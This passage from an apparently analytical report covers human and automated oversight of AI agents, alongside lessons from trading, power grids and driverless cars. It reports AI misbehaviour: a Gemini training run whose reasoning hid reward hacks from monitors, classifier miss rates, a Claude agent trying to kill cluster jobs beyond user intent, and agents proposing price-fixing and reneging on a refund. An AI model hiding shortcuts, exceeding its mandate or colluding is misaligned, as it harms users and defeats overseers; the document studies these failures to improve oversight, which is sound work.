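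Researchers could test whether audits find serious defects by planting some. They might give auditors enough time and full access to examine forty hiring systems, half of them with a planted defect, such as a bias against older applicants or an agent that can access the payroll. If the auditors still missed most of the defects, stricter enforcement would mainly produce paperwork. For agents, the researchers should introduce some defects after the audit, through a model update, and see whether anyone notices.

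New York City could measure the effect of enforcement by sending inspectors to a random half of the employers it knows use automated hiring tools, then comparing the two groups a year later. If the inspected employers published more audits but kept the same tools with the same impact ratios, the city would know that it had to change the law as well as the inspections.

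## Can people supervise systems that act on their own?

Most audits and reviews happen before deployment or at long intervals afterwards. In between, deployers usually rely on a person to notice when the system goes wrong and step in. European law will soon require such a person for high-risk systems, but this requirement does not ensure that the person can supervise well.

### What Article 14 requires

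The AI Act's rule on human oversight takes effect with the other postponed high-risk requirements, starting in December 2027. The current text, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can "effectively" oversee them during use. The people who do this must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch for unexpected behaviour
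- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system at all
- interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar, so that it halts in a safe state

A stricter rule covers remote biometric identification, such as cameras that recognise faces in a crowd. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. But EU or national law can waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum, where a false match could cause some of the most serious harm.

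Article 14 leaves open how closely anyone must watch. It requires oversight "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use", which could mean several things. With the office agent that rejected warehouse applicants, for example, a manager could:

- approve each rejection before the agent sends it
- watch the agent's activity and stop it if something looks wrong
- read a report every Friday and write to anyone the agent rejected by mistake

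Human approval can prevent harm before a system acts, and live monitoring may catch it in time, but a weekly review works only for mistakes that someone can find and undo. Reed and colleagues argue that retrospective supervision becomes ineffective for managing the risks of autonomous AI. That seems too strong for small refunds, which a shop can correct a week later, but it is fair for cases like the false tip that Claude sent to a police website, which went undiscovered for two months.

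Gardhouse and colleagues think the Act's approach to oversight suits agents badly, because developers intend agents to work largely without people. The Act includes a duty to stay aware of automation bias, but Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) argue in *Automation bias in the AI Act* that it concentrates on providers and does not deal adequately with design and context as causes of the bias. An official with ten seconds for each case will probably defer to the machine even if she understands the bias well.

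Regulators will also find the duty hard to check. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) points out that traditional compliance testing cannot easily handle a requirement for effective oversight. It is much easier for an inspector to confirm that a system has a stop button than to confirm that the person overseeing it would press the button in time.

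### How well people judge what a machine proposes

In a 2022 article, Ben Green examined 41 policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms. He found that most of them assumed people could tell good algorithmic advice from bad, which research suggested they could not do reliably. He also argued that the policies made faulty algorithms seem acceptable, because an agency could point to the official who had the final say. If something went wrong, that official could take the blame for a system somebody else had chosen, so supervision meant to establish responsibility can put it on the wrong person.

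The broadest evidence on performance comes from a 2024 meta-analysis by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone, which combined 370 results from 106 experiments comparing people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, people working with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better.

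Results varied widely around the average, depending on the task. Where people were better than the AI, the combination beat both by 0.46 standard deviations. Where the AI was better, adding a person reduced performance by 0.54 standard deviations, presumably because people often overrode the AI when it was right. If that pattern holds, the case for having a person check each decision gets weaker as AI improves.

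The experiments date from 2020 to mid-2023 and mostly involved advice on single decisions, so they are only indirect evidence about agents. They also measured average performance. A supervisor who spoils several good decisions but prevents one disaster may be worth having, and these averages would not show that.

In a 2025 randomised trial, Ihsan Qazi and colleagues asked 44 doctors in Pakistan to diagnose six written cases with help from a language model. All the doctors had been trained to use AI and were free to ignore the model. For half of them, the researchers planted errors in the model's advice on three of the cases. Those doctors scored about 73% on average, compared with 85% for the others. Some of the gap reflects the loss of good advice, because the comparison group also had AI help.

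### What people approve when an agent asks

Some of the best data on supervision in ordinary work comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers. Until August 2026, it needed the user's approval by default before running a command or changing a file, although users could turn this requirement off.

*Measuring agent autonomy*, jc-aiwiki's summary of a study Anthropic published in February, reports that new users let an AI agent run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with at least 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Interruptions also increased, from 5% of turns to about 9%, where a turn is a stretch of work between two messages from the user. One explanation is that experienced users stop approving each act and instead watch the agent, stepping in when they see a problem. But some may just have found the settings they wanted all along, as Anthropic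 acknowledged in text reprinted in The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). An interruption might also mean either that the user spotted a danger or only that they changed their mind about a minor detail.

Anthropic reports in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that users who still saw prompts approved 97% of them. Most of the commands were probably harmless, so the approval rate alone cannot show whether users were reading the prompts, and Anthropic ran an experiment to find out.

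A research vendor hired 1,053 testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it would measure. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic gave the same commands to an AI classifier, a model that decides whether to allow or block an action, and it blocked 937 of them, or 89%.

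The testers were working in someone else's test environment and had little to lose, so programmers protecting their own code might do better. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the result, because customers get more done when the agent interrupts them less. But the gap is very large, and the decline over a session is what one would expect from people who have clicked "approve" fifty times without consequences.

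The testers, clicking through prompts, caught only 6 commands that the classifier missed. Together, they would have stopped 943 of the 1,053 commands, or 89.6%, about half a percentage point more than the classifier alone.

### The arithmetic of review

Even a perfectly attentive reviewer has limited time. If an agent acts every 5 seconds and a person needs 30 seconds to check each action, checking everything takes 30 / 5 = 6 people per agent, working without breaks. If the agent runs day and night, those six positions must be covered for 168 hours a week. A full-time employee works about 40 hours, so the deployer would need about 25 staff per agent, which few deployers would accept.

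Checking a random 1% of acts is much cheaper. The agent takes 720 acts an hour, so the reviewer reads about seven of them, which takes under four minutes, and one person can cover about 16 agents. If the agent commits *n* harmful acts, the chance that at least one is in the sample is:

chance = 1 − 0.99^*n*

This assumes that reviewers recognise every harmful act in the sample. If they recognised only 13.6%, as the testers did, the 0.99 would become 0.99864.

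| Harmful acts | Chance of catching at least one, perfect reviewer | Chance with a 13.6% recognition rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 10% | 1% |
| 100 | 63% | 13% |
| 500 | 99% | 49% |

Sampling would work reasonably well for the vending machine, which lost money through many similar small mistakes. But it is nearly useless against an agent that does one terrible thing, such as deleting a hospital's records.

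Reviewers can do better by choosing which actions to check. In its February study, Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of the actions agents took through its public programming interface looked irreversible. At that rate, the agent in this example would take about six irreversible actions an hour, and a person could spend two minutes on each while covering five agents. But no person has time to find those six among the hour's 720 actions, so that sorting would have to be automated.

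### AI systems that watch other AI systems

Developers increasingly use another AI model to supervise systems that act on their own. Since August, new Claude Code sessions on most plans have run by default in "auto mode", in which a classifier model decides whether risky actions go ahead. In October, Anthropic announced that it would extend this to most Claude apps. According to Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, Claude works nine times longer between interruptions in auto mode than under the old default.

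Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains the design. Harmless acts, such as reading a file, go through without a check, and so do edits inside the user's own project, which are easy to undo. For everything else:

1. A fast filter decides whether the act might be dangerous, leaning towards yes.
2. If it flags the act, the classifier reasons about it more carefully and either allows or blocks it.
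3. After a block, the agent looks for a safer way to do the job.
4. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, a person has to decide.

The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that they cannot lead the classifier to a bad decision, but this means the classifier sometimes lacks useful context.

In Anthropic's early tests, the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions and missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a request to tidy up some work does not obviously permit the agent to delete the history of that work.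 People also disagree about what an instruction covers, so better models may not remove this kind of error entirely.

Anthropic, which uses auto mode itself, describes a case in which Claude tried to shut down processes across about two thousand units of a computing cluster. This would have destroyed training jobs on hundreds of chips, but the classifier stopped it. A tired engineer reviewing the fiftieth prompt of the day might well have approved it.

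The company also compared sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a serious harmful act that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode and may have used each for different work.

The software developer Simon Willison pointed out that auto mode still missed 11% of the dangerous commands in the experiment. Anthropic advises people to keep reviewing high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. A monitor built from a model similar to the agent's may also share the agent's weaknesses, which is a version of Kolt's worry about many agents with the same flaw.

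Monitoring also costs money. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's new security controls, which include more monitoring of models by other models, add about 20% on average to the computation needed for parts of its training. A company under pressure from competitors might be tempted to cut back on such controls to save computation. Outside tests are therefore important. METR found gaps when it reviewed the system OpenAI was using in July 2026 to watch its internal agents.

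People still have to decide what the monitor should block, handle the cases it refers to them, investigate its failures and test it. This is more manageable than approving every action, but a bad decision about the monitor's rules affects every agent it watches.

It is unclear whether such an arrangement would satisfy Article 14. A provider can include an AI monitor among the measures it builds into a high-risk system, but the Act requires that "natural persons" be able to oversee the system. A regulator might accept the arrangement if a person supervises the monitor and can stop the agent. It would be harder to justify if the person sees only what the monitor passes on.

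### When written reasoning becomes less informative

A monitor can also read a model's chain of thought, the text it writes while working out what to do. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reports that this can be far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone. An agent that plans to cheat may write down the plan before its actions look suspicious. But Guan, Wang and colleagues warn in *Monitoring Monitorability*, the paper behind that report, that this advantage may be fragile under different training methods.

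Google has described a training error that fits the warning. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) is the company's account of its safety work on that model, and the figures come from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). In one small training run that was not part of any released model, Google accidentally applied a penalty for "reward hacking" to the model's written reasoning. A model reward hacks when it gets a high score by a shortcut, such as writing a program that passes the tests without solving the problem.

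The penalty made the model write less about shortcuts but did not reduce how often it took them. Words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in its reasoning, while signs of hacking in its solutions increased by 26%. The share of hacks that its reasoning never mentioned rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% by the end. If the signs in the solutions are a good guide to the number of hacks, the number of unmentioned hacks roughly quadrupled (1.26 × 36.4 / 11.2 ≈ 4.1).

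According to a passage from the report quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), the model kept mentioning its hacks about as often as before in a comparable run where the penalty was computed without access to the reasoning. This comparison makes it likely that the penalty caused the change.

The run was small, and at the end the model's reasoning still revealed most of its hacks. But a supervisor who read only the reasoning would have thought the model was improving, which is worrying. A monitor like Anthropic's, which judges only actions, would avoid this problem but miss plans that had not yet led to a suspicious act. The two methods therefore work better together than alone. Google found the problem by comparing the reasoning with the solutions, a check that people can repeat during training but that few deployers could carry out.

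### How quickly people can stop an agent

Stopping an agent should be easier than noticing a problem, but OpenAI's halt system may need 35 seconds to do it. In that time, an agent that acts every 5 seconds would take seven more steps, and a group of 300 such agents would take 2,100. That delay is tolerable for most office work, but in automated trading a few seconds can be expensive.

The 35 seconds start when someone gives the halt order, but noticing the problem usually takes much longer. OpenAI took days to notice its agents' attack on Hugging Face, and a faster halt system would barely have shortened that delay. A halt order also only prevents further actions, so somebody still has to repair the damage already done.

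### Whether better design would help

Defenders of human supervision can reply that approving hundreds of small commands is a badly designed job, and that people's failure at it is little evidence against better-designed supervision. Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, argue that developers can choose how much autonomy an agent has rather than letting its abilities determine it. They describe five levels according to the user's role, from an operator who directs the work to an observer who mostly watches. A developer could build a very capable agent that still consults its user before important steps.

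Data from Claude Code partly support this reply. Users rejected only 3% of prompts about individual commands but 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval. People evidently pay more attention when decisions are less frequent and matter more to them. But users may reject a plan because it is inefficient or not to their taste, so the 39% figure does not show that they would spot a dangerous one. A harmless plan can also lead to a harmful step that was not in it.

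Delays would give people time to think before an agent's actions become irreversible. A bank could hold an agent's unusually large payments for an hour, and a company could keep deleted files for a month. This is one of the most promising changes because it works even if the reviewer is slow. Delays are of little use where the agent has to act immediately, as when it balances supply and demand on a power grid.

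Training reviewers is a more doubtful remedy, given how the doctors in Pakistan did. Regular practice at catching real errors might work better than general lessons about AI. Airports already do something like this by adding images of fake weapons to X-rays of real luggage, which keeps screeners alert and measures how many they miss. A deployer could likewise show its reviewers fake dangerous requests, much as Anthropic did with its testers, and temporarily reassign anyone whose attention had lapsed.

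Adding a second reviewer, as Article 14 requires for biometric identification, would still leave most dangerous acts undetected if each reviewer caught only 13.6% of them. Working independently, the two would together catch about 25%. They might catch fewer if each assumed the other was being careful.

Green proposed that agencies should have to show, before adopting an algorithm, that it is suitable for the decision and produce evidence that the proposed form of oversight works. This would be a useful addition to Article 14, because deployers would have to test their supervisors as well as their software. Small deployers could not easily run such tests, so providers or regulators would have to do some of the work.

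A field experiment could settle much of this disagreement. Companies could randomly assign real work to agents under four arrangements: human approval of every act, an AI monitor alone, a monitor plus occasional human approval, and a monitor plus trained reviewers who handle only plans and irreversible acts, with a delay before each irreversible act. The researchers would plant harmless imitations of dangerous acts and measure how many each arrangement caught, how long that took, and how often people blocked something useful. The experiment should run for months, because reviewers who are attentive for an hour may not stay attentive that long.

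The most informative result would be the share of the monitor's misses that people caught. In Anthropic's experiment, the classifier missed 116 dangerous commands, and the testers caught 6 of them, or about 5%. If well-designed supervision caught half, the case for keeping people in the process would be strong even with very good monitors. If it still caught only about 5%, supervision might be worth keeping for responsibility and legitimacy, but deployers could no longer present it as a way to catch what the monitor misses.

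## What automated markets and infrastructure show

Machines were acting faster than people can follow on financial exchanges and power grids long before anyone built agents on language models. Self-driving cars now do so on public roads. Investigators have studied accidents in all three fields and, in most cases, established what stopped the machine.

### Five seconds in May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share indices fell by 5–6% in a few minutes and recovered almost as quickly, in what is now known as the flash crash. The staffs of two American regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), reconstructed it almost second by second in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010).

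Investors were already nervous about European debt. At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. The program aimed to sell 9% of the number of contracts traded in the previous minute, whatever the price. It finished in 20 minutes. An earlier sale of the same size by the same company, done partly by hand and partly with programs that took account of price, had taken more than five hours.

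High-frequency trading firms, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts and soon began trading them among themselves. In one 14-second stretch they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings. A program that sets its sales by volume treats all this trading as demand. If it sells 9% of volume, and volume rises from 10,000 contracts a minute to 20,000, it sells 1,800 a minute instead of 900, even if no new buyer has arrived.

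At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused trading in the contract for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price stabilised, then began to rise. The selling program kept running until about 2:51, so the pause probably worked by giving buyers time to return. A single case cannot prove that the price would otherwise have kept falling, but Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2010), in *The Flash Crash*, recommended more short pauses. They found that high-frequency traders had worsened the crash but had not caused it.

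A second crisis followed in individual shares. Many firms had programmed their trading systems to pause after large price moves so that staff could check whether the data were wrong and how much risk the firm was carrying. Some staff feared a catastrophe they had not yet heard about. Some firms went back to trading by hand but could follow only a few shares, because volume had risen nearly tenfold. Others withdrew. With so few buyers left, some shares sold for a penny. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades.

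Automatic pauses therefore helped end the first crisis but contributed to the second. In the first, the exchange paused trading for everyone at once, for five seconds. In the second, firms paused separately and each withdrew its own bids from the market, which shows that a limit protecting one participant can leave the others worse off.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

On 1 August 2012 the American broker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the SEC order penalising the firm, explains how the loss happened.

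Knight was updating the software that sent its orders to exchanges. A technician forgot to copy the new code to one of eight servers, which still held a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new orders happened to switch this old function on. It should have stopped buying or selling once it had filled a customer's order, but in 2005 engineers had moved the part that counted the shares and never retested the rest. The server kept sending orders, and Knight made four million trades from 212 customer orders.

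People had several chances to prevent or limit the damage:

- From about 8:01 a.m. an internal system sent staff 97 emails that named the faulty function. Nobody acted on them before the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them.
- Soon after the opening, senior staff saw a large position building up in one account. Their monitoring screen did not display the account's limit or raise an alarm, and it lagged when trading was heavy.
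- Engineers removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly. This switched on the old function there too.

The account had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could block an order. Knight ended up with about $6.65 billion of unwanted positions, counting both shares it had bought and shares it had sold without owning them. The positions grew by an average of roughly $2.5 million a second, so a working limit would have stopped the trading almost at once.

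In this case, the law was already in place. In November 2010, the SEC had adopted a rule requiring automatic limits, and most of it had applied since July 2011. Knight's compliance department had reviewed the firm's controls, mainly by listing them and confirming that they worked, and decided that they satisfied the rule. Nobody had asked what would happen if the order-sending software itself went wrong.

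### Limits that act before the trade

Knight broke the market access rule, which covers brokers that can send orders directly to an exchange. According to the SEC's *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014), these brokers need automated checks that reject an order before it reaches the market if it would exceed a preset financial limit, has an implausible size or price, or appears to be a duplicate. The broker must keep the financial limits under its "direct and exclusive control", so a customer's trading program cannot loosen its own limit. Brokers can rely on manual checks only for orders that people handle entirely by hand.

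The SEC lets each broker set its own limits but requires them to be "appropriate", expects the broker to justify them, and makes its chief executive certify the system every year. Because the law sets a general standard and the broker's system applies a fixed number, regulators need not revise a figure every time trading changes, and no machine has to decide what is appropriate. This avoids much of the trouble with compute thresholds. A similar law could require anyone who lets an AI agent spend money to set a limit in a payment system that the agent cannot alter.

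Price bands deal with a danger that no single broker can see. For each share, American exchanges set a band around the average price of the previous five minutes. If the average is $50 and the band is 5%, the share cannot trade below $47.50 or above $52.50. With that band in place, nobody could have sold a $50 share for a penny. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in it pauses for five minutes. Exchanges also halt the whole market when the S&P 500 falls by 7% in a day. This happened four times in March 2020, and the exchanges later reviewed those halts in the *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021).

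Fixed limits also stop activity that people would want to continue. On 24 August 2015, when prices fell steeply at the opening, price bands caused nearly 1,300 trading halts. According to *Key Findings On SEC's Aug. 24 Data Dump*, an analysis on etf.com, 60% of them interrupted trading in securities whose prices were recovering from their lows.

### The same order, warned and blocked

A mistake at Citigroup allows an unusually direct comparison between hard limits and human attention. On 2 May 2022 a trader in London meant to sell $58 million of shares but typed the figure into the wrong box, creating an order for $444 billion. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) later fined the bank £27.8 million, and the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) describes how the bank's systems handled the order.

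The trader first saw a pop-up window containing 711 warnings, of which only 18 lines were visible without scrolling. The Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises the soundness of banks, counted 65 of the warnings as hard blocks, which a trader cannot override. These stopped $248 billion of the order. The trader overrode all the other warnings. A second window showed the remaining total, about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

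The bank's trading system blocked a little more, divided the rest into small pieces to sell over the day, and automatically suspended another $163 billion as trading went on. The trader cancelled the order after 14 minutes, by which time Citigroup had sold $1.4 billion of shares and an index of European shares had briefly fallen by 4%. Monitoring staff received 284 alerts and escalated none. Another team emailed about the problem 20 minutes after the cancellation.

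Hard limits blocked most of the oversized order, and a person cancelled what remained. Hard limits could have blocked all of it. The bank's New York desk had blocked oversized baskets of shares since 2013, but nobody had installed the same block in London. London's existing limit, $2 billion for each share in the basket, was too high to be much use.

### Prices that rise without an agreement

A computer can identify a $444 billion order as a mistake from its size alone. Collusion is much harder to specify. Firms collude when they agree to keep prices high instead of competing, but pricing programs can arrive at similar prices without any agreement.

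The best-known evidence is a 2020 study by Emilio Calvano and colleagues. They simulated a market in which each firm set its prices by Q-learning, a simple method in which a program tries different actions, records the profit that follows and gradually comes to favour the best ones. The programs could see past prices but could not communicate. The researchers measured the result as:

profit gain = (actual profit − competitive profit) ÷ (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

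With two firms, the profit gain was typically between 0.7 and 0.9, where 0 means full competition and 1 means the firms earn as much as a monopoly would. When the researchers forced one program to cut its price, the other cut its price too, and both then gradually returned to the higher level. Human cartels use the same threat of retaliation to stop members from undercutting each other, but nobody had programmed the software to retaliate.

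These programs needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to learn, far longer than most shops could wait. Language models avoid this delay because their training already covers a good deal about pricing. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) discusses a study by Sara Fish and colleagues, who described their experiments as the first on whether such agents collude without being told to. Agents built on GPT-4 soon settled on prices well above the competitive level, although their instructions didn't mention collusion. Agents whose instructions included a reminder that a lower price usually sells more units charged less than the others, but still more than they would have under full competition.

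A little arithmetic helps to show when this should happen. Suppose *n* firms share a monopoly profit of π equally in each period. A firm that undercuts the others takes the whole π once, and a price war then leaves everyone with nothing. Let *d* be the value today of a dollar earned next period. Keeping prices high pays if:

(π / *n*) / (1 − *d*) ≥ π, which simplifies to *d* ≥ 1 − 1/*n*

With two firms, *d* has to be at least 0.5, and with ten it has to be at least 0.9, so collusion should be harder with more firms. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) notes that laboratory experiments with people confirm this, while most studies of pricing algorithms cover only two firms. Those studies may well exaggerate the risk of collusion in markets with many firms. But faster pricing makes collusion easier. If programs change prices every minute, a dollar earned next period is worth almost exactly as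 much as a dollar now, so *d* is close to 1.

The agents in an experiment are also more alike than real competitors. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) presents a model in which differences in patience undermine collusion, because the less patient agent has more to gain from undercutting. It also uses agents built on the language model DeepSeek-R1 to study how such differences affect prices.

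The most persuasive evidence from outside the laboratory comes from German petrol stations. *Who Leads and Who Collects* reports that in places with two competing stations, margins rose after both adopted pricing software but not when only one did. The researchers had to infer from price patterns which stations had adopted the software, so the finding is less certain than one based on company records. Other work cited in the paper found that prices can rise for every seller when only some have faster software.

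Shoppers' own agents may not protect them. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes research in which a platform and its sellers each learned to exploit the biases of customers' shopping agents, again without any agreement.

### Why competition law struggles

American law prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies in restraint of trade, and EU law prohibits agreements and "concerted practices". Investigators therefore look for contact between competitors, such as emails or meetings. A shopkeeper who only watches a competitor's prices and matches them breaks no law, and banning this would be hard without also banning ordinary competition.

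The law can deal with pricing software when people have made an agreement. Two sellers who agree to use the same program to keep prices up have formed an ordinary cartel. Competitors who pass confidential data to one supplier may also be liable. The US Justice Department made a claim of this kind in 2024 against RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords, and the company agreed to settle in 2025. The case is harder when two companies buy similar agents and separately tell them to maximise profit. Reed and colleagues point out that agents trained on overlapping data may converge on the same strategy without collaborating.

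Lawmakers could prohibit the result instead, but a court would then have to decide what the competitive price of petrol was on a given day. Lawmakers could also require tests in advance. A regulator might test a pricing agent against a simulated competitor that cuts its prices, then check whether the agent retaliates and returns to a high price. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (2026) cites a paper that calls for certification before AI agents make market decisions.

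Hard limits are less useful here. A cap on prices would prevent the worst results but need constant revision. Since 2011, Austria has limited how often petrol stations may raise their prices, while letting them cut prices at any time. A rule like that slows automated pricing, but it also gives stations less reason to cut prices, because they may have to wait until the next day to raise them again.

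### A general agent in a shop

In the first phase of Anthropic's vending machine experiment, Project Vend, a Claude agent sold metal cubes below cost, gave steep discounts and failed to notice when customers were exploiting its prices. Gardhouse and colleagues recount that when people told Claude it was a computer program and could not deliver drinks in a blazer, it tried to contact Anthropic's security team.

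In the second phase, Anthropic gave the agent better tools and made it follow procedures, such as looking up costs and delivery times before quoting a price. Anthropic credited these procedures with much of the improvement. The second agent, acting as chief executive, was less useful. It reduced the number of discounts but approved most requests for lenient treatment. It was built on a similar model to the shopkeeper, so customers could exploit similar weaknesses in both.

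At the Wall Street Journal, reporters used forged documents about a company board decision to persuade the agents to stop charging for goods. Gardhouse and colleagues put the loss at more than $1,000, though the figure in the headline they cite is in the hundreds. A spending cap would have kept the agent from buying a PlayStation but would not have helped it tell a genuine board decision from a forged one.

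Later experiments have used simulated markets with several agents. In November 2025 Microsoft researchers reported that agents buying for customers tended to accept the first reasonable offer they received, which rewarded fast sellers over good ones. In February 2026 Andon Labs, the company that ran the vending machines with Anthropic, described a simulation in which it told several agents running competing machines to do whatever it took to maximise their bank balance. Claude Opus 4.6 proposed price-fixing to its competitors. It also promised a customer a refund, then decided not to pay it.

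This is weak evidence about ordinary shops, because the instruction was extreme, the model may have recognised that it was in a simulation, and newer models have replaced it. But it suggests that competition law could sometimes handle agents that negotiate in plain language more easily than the programs in the Calvano study, which did not communicate. Investigators already look for written offers to fix prices.

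### Supervising after the fact

Financial regulators have traditionally learned from failures by finding out why one firm broke a rule, then telling other firms to guard against the same problem. Reed and colleagues doubt that this will work well for AI agents. An agent may not respond the same way twice and cannot reliably explain what it did, so regulators would learn little from one breach about the next. This concern seems overstated for an agent that repeats its mistakes, like the one in Project Vend, which gave away discounts week after week, but it is fair for rare failures.

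They also argue that a firm that carefully monitors its agents produces evidence against itself, so it may prefer not to know what they do. The market access rule partly addresses this problem, since the SEC penalised Knight for its poor controls and not only for the resulting trades.

The FCA has recognised part of the problem in its Mills Review (2026), a study of AI in retail financial services that Reed and colleagues quote. The review warns of "a potential gap" between what AI systems decide and the regulator's ability to identify someone responsible. British financial firms must name senior managers who are personally accountable for parts of the business. This arrangement depends on managers being able to know what the business is doing and change it, but an AI agent may deal with thousands of customers before the manager sees a monthly report.

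Checking firms individually can also miss the risk that many of them sell at the same moment. This could happen if their agents are built on similar models, even when each firm's controls look sound. People can also act alike without intending to, as in a bank run, contrary to Reed and colleagues' claim that correlated behaviour among humans is always intentional. But similar agents could start acting alike faster than people do.

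Sarah Breeden, deputy governor of the Bank of England, thinks trading agents that react in unison could amplify volatility and may need new regulation (Constantin, 2026, *Bank of England’s Breeden warns AI agents could trigger market meltdowns*). In November, Jonathan Hall of the Bank's Financial Policy Committee said such agents could also collude and threaten the supply of willing buyers and sellers (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*). Knowledge at Wharton's *How AI Planning Could Create Financial Market Fragility* (2026) describes one way this could happen, with well-informed AI speculators coordinating to manipulate investors who buy because prices are rising. These are forecasts and models, and nobody has yet traced a crash to AI agents of this kind.

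The proposed responses mostly act before or during a crisis. A parliamentary committee asked for AI-specific stress tests of the financial system by the end of 2026. The Bank of England has also explored trading "kill switches", according to Computer Weekly's *Bank of England explores trading ‘kill switches’ to contain AI meltdowns* (2026). The second crisis of May 2010 is a reason for caution about kill switches, because switching off many firms' agents at once would also remove many of the buyers.

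### Relays in the power grid

When a tree touches a power line, the current surges and can start a fire or destroy equipment within seconds. A protective relay measures the current and voltage on the line and compares them with fixed settings. If a reading crosses a setting, the relay opens a circuit breaker without human approval and disconnects the line, often within a tenth of a second. Relays further away wait slightly longer, so that the breaker nearest the fault opens first and as few customers as possible lose power. Control room operators investigate afterwards and decide how to restore service, although some lines reconnect automatically.

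Both human operators and automatic relays failed in the blackout of 14 August 2003. Alarm software in an Ohio control room had stopped working, and for more than an hour the operators did not realise that their lines were failing one after another. As the remaining lines carried more power, a relay on one of them reacted to the heavy load and low voltage as if there were a fault, and disconnected a working line. The power moved to other lines, whose relays disconnected them too. About 50 million people in the United States and Canada lost electricity. As in the flash crash, each device protected its own part of the system, but together they made the failure spread. Regulators later required grid companies to set relays to tolerate heavier loads.

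Government guidance on AI in industrial control systems leaves such devices in place. In December 2025, American, Australian and other security agencies published joint principles for operators of factories, water systems and power plants. The agencies recommended sending data out to an AI system instead of giving it standing access to the controls, keeping a person involved in critical decisions, and making sure the plant can fail safely. They also advised against letting language models make safety decisions. The guidance is voluntary, but an operator who followed it would use a general-purpose model for advice and still rely on the relay to disconnect the line.

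### Certifying a driver

No single measurement, such as a current or a price, can show whether a car is being driven safely. A car going at 30 miles an hour may be safe or about to hit a child. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 therefore relies mainly on approval in advance, including what Reed and colleagues call "effectively a driving test" for the vehicle.

Under the Act, a self-driving car must be able to drive safely and legally without anyone watching it, ready to intervene immediately. The government must set safety principles aimed at making these cars at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. A company must take responsibility for how each authorised car drives, and the person in the driver's seat is generally immune from prosecution for how it drives itself. Officials can suspend or withdraw an authorisation if a car turns out to be unsafe. The Act was not yet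 fully in force in 2026, and the government was aiming for the second half of 2027.

Parliament has in effect decided that prior testing, a responsible company and continued checks can replace a constantly attentive driver. American experience suggests that the continued checks are essential. In December 2025 Waymo recalled the software in about 3,000 driverless cars because some had driven past stopped school buses. Software recalls are quick because a company can update every car remotely, but an update may not fix the problem. The school district in Austin said that several of the incidents happened after Waymo had already tried to fix it.

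An accident in San Francisco in October 2023 gives more reason to worry about relying on built-in limits. Another car knocked a pedestrian into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise. The driverless car hit her and stopped. Its software then misjudged the collision and carried out its standard safety manoeuvre of pulling over, dragging her about 20 feet. Its designers had not specified a safe response for when a person was trapped under the car. Cruise recalled the software in all 950 of its cars.

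### How far hard limits carry over

| Field | What restrained the machine | What engineers or officials could specify | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share trading | Order limits, price bands and pauses | Size, price and speed of change | Limits missing, set too high or interrupting a recovery |
| Power grids | Relays | Current and voltage | Relays spread a failure by disconnecting healthy lines |
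| Self-driving cars | Prior approval, testing and recalls | Performance on known kinds of road | Situations that nobody tested |
| Pricing programs | Very little | Frequency of price changes, at most | High prices without an agreement |

In the first three fields, people rarely stopped a fast failure while it was happening, and nobody relied on the machine having good values. People set the limits, decided when to restart and repaired the damage. This gives some support to the view that limits must be built into the system, but only for hard limits, and only under the three conditions these fields met: engineers could measure something closely connected to the harm, every dangerous act had to pass through a point they controlled, and stopping was usually safer than carrying on.

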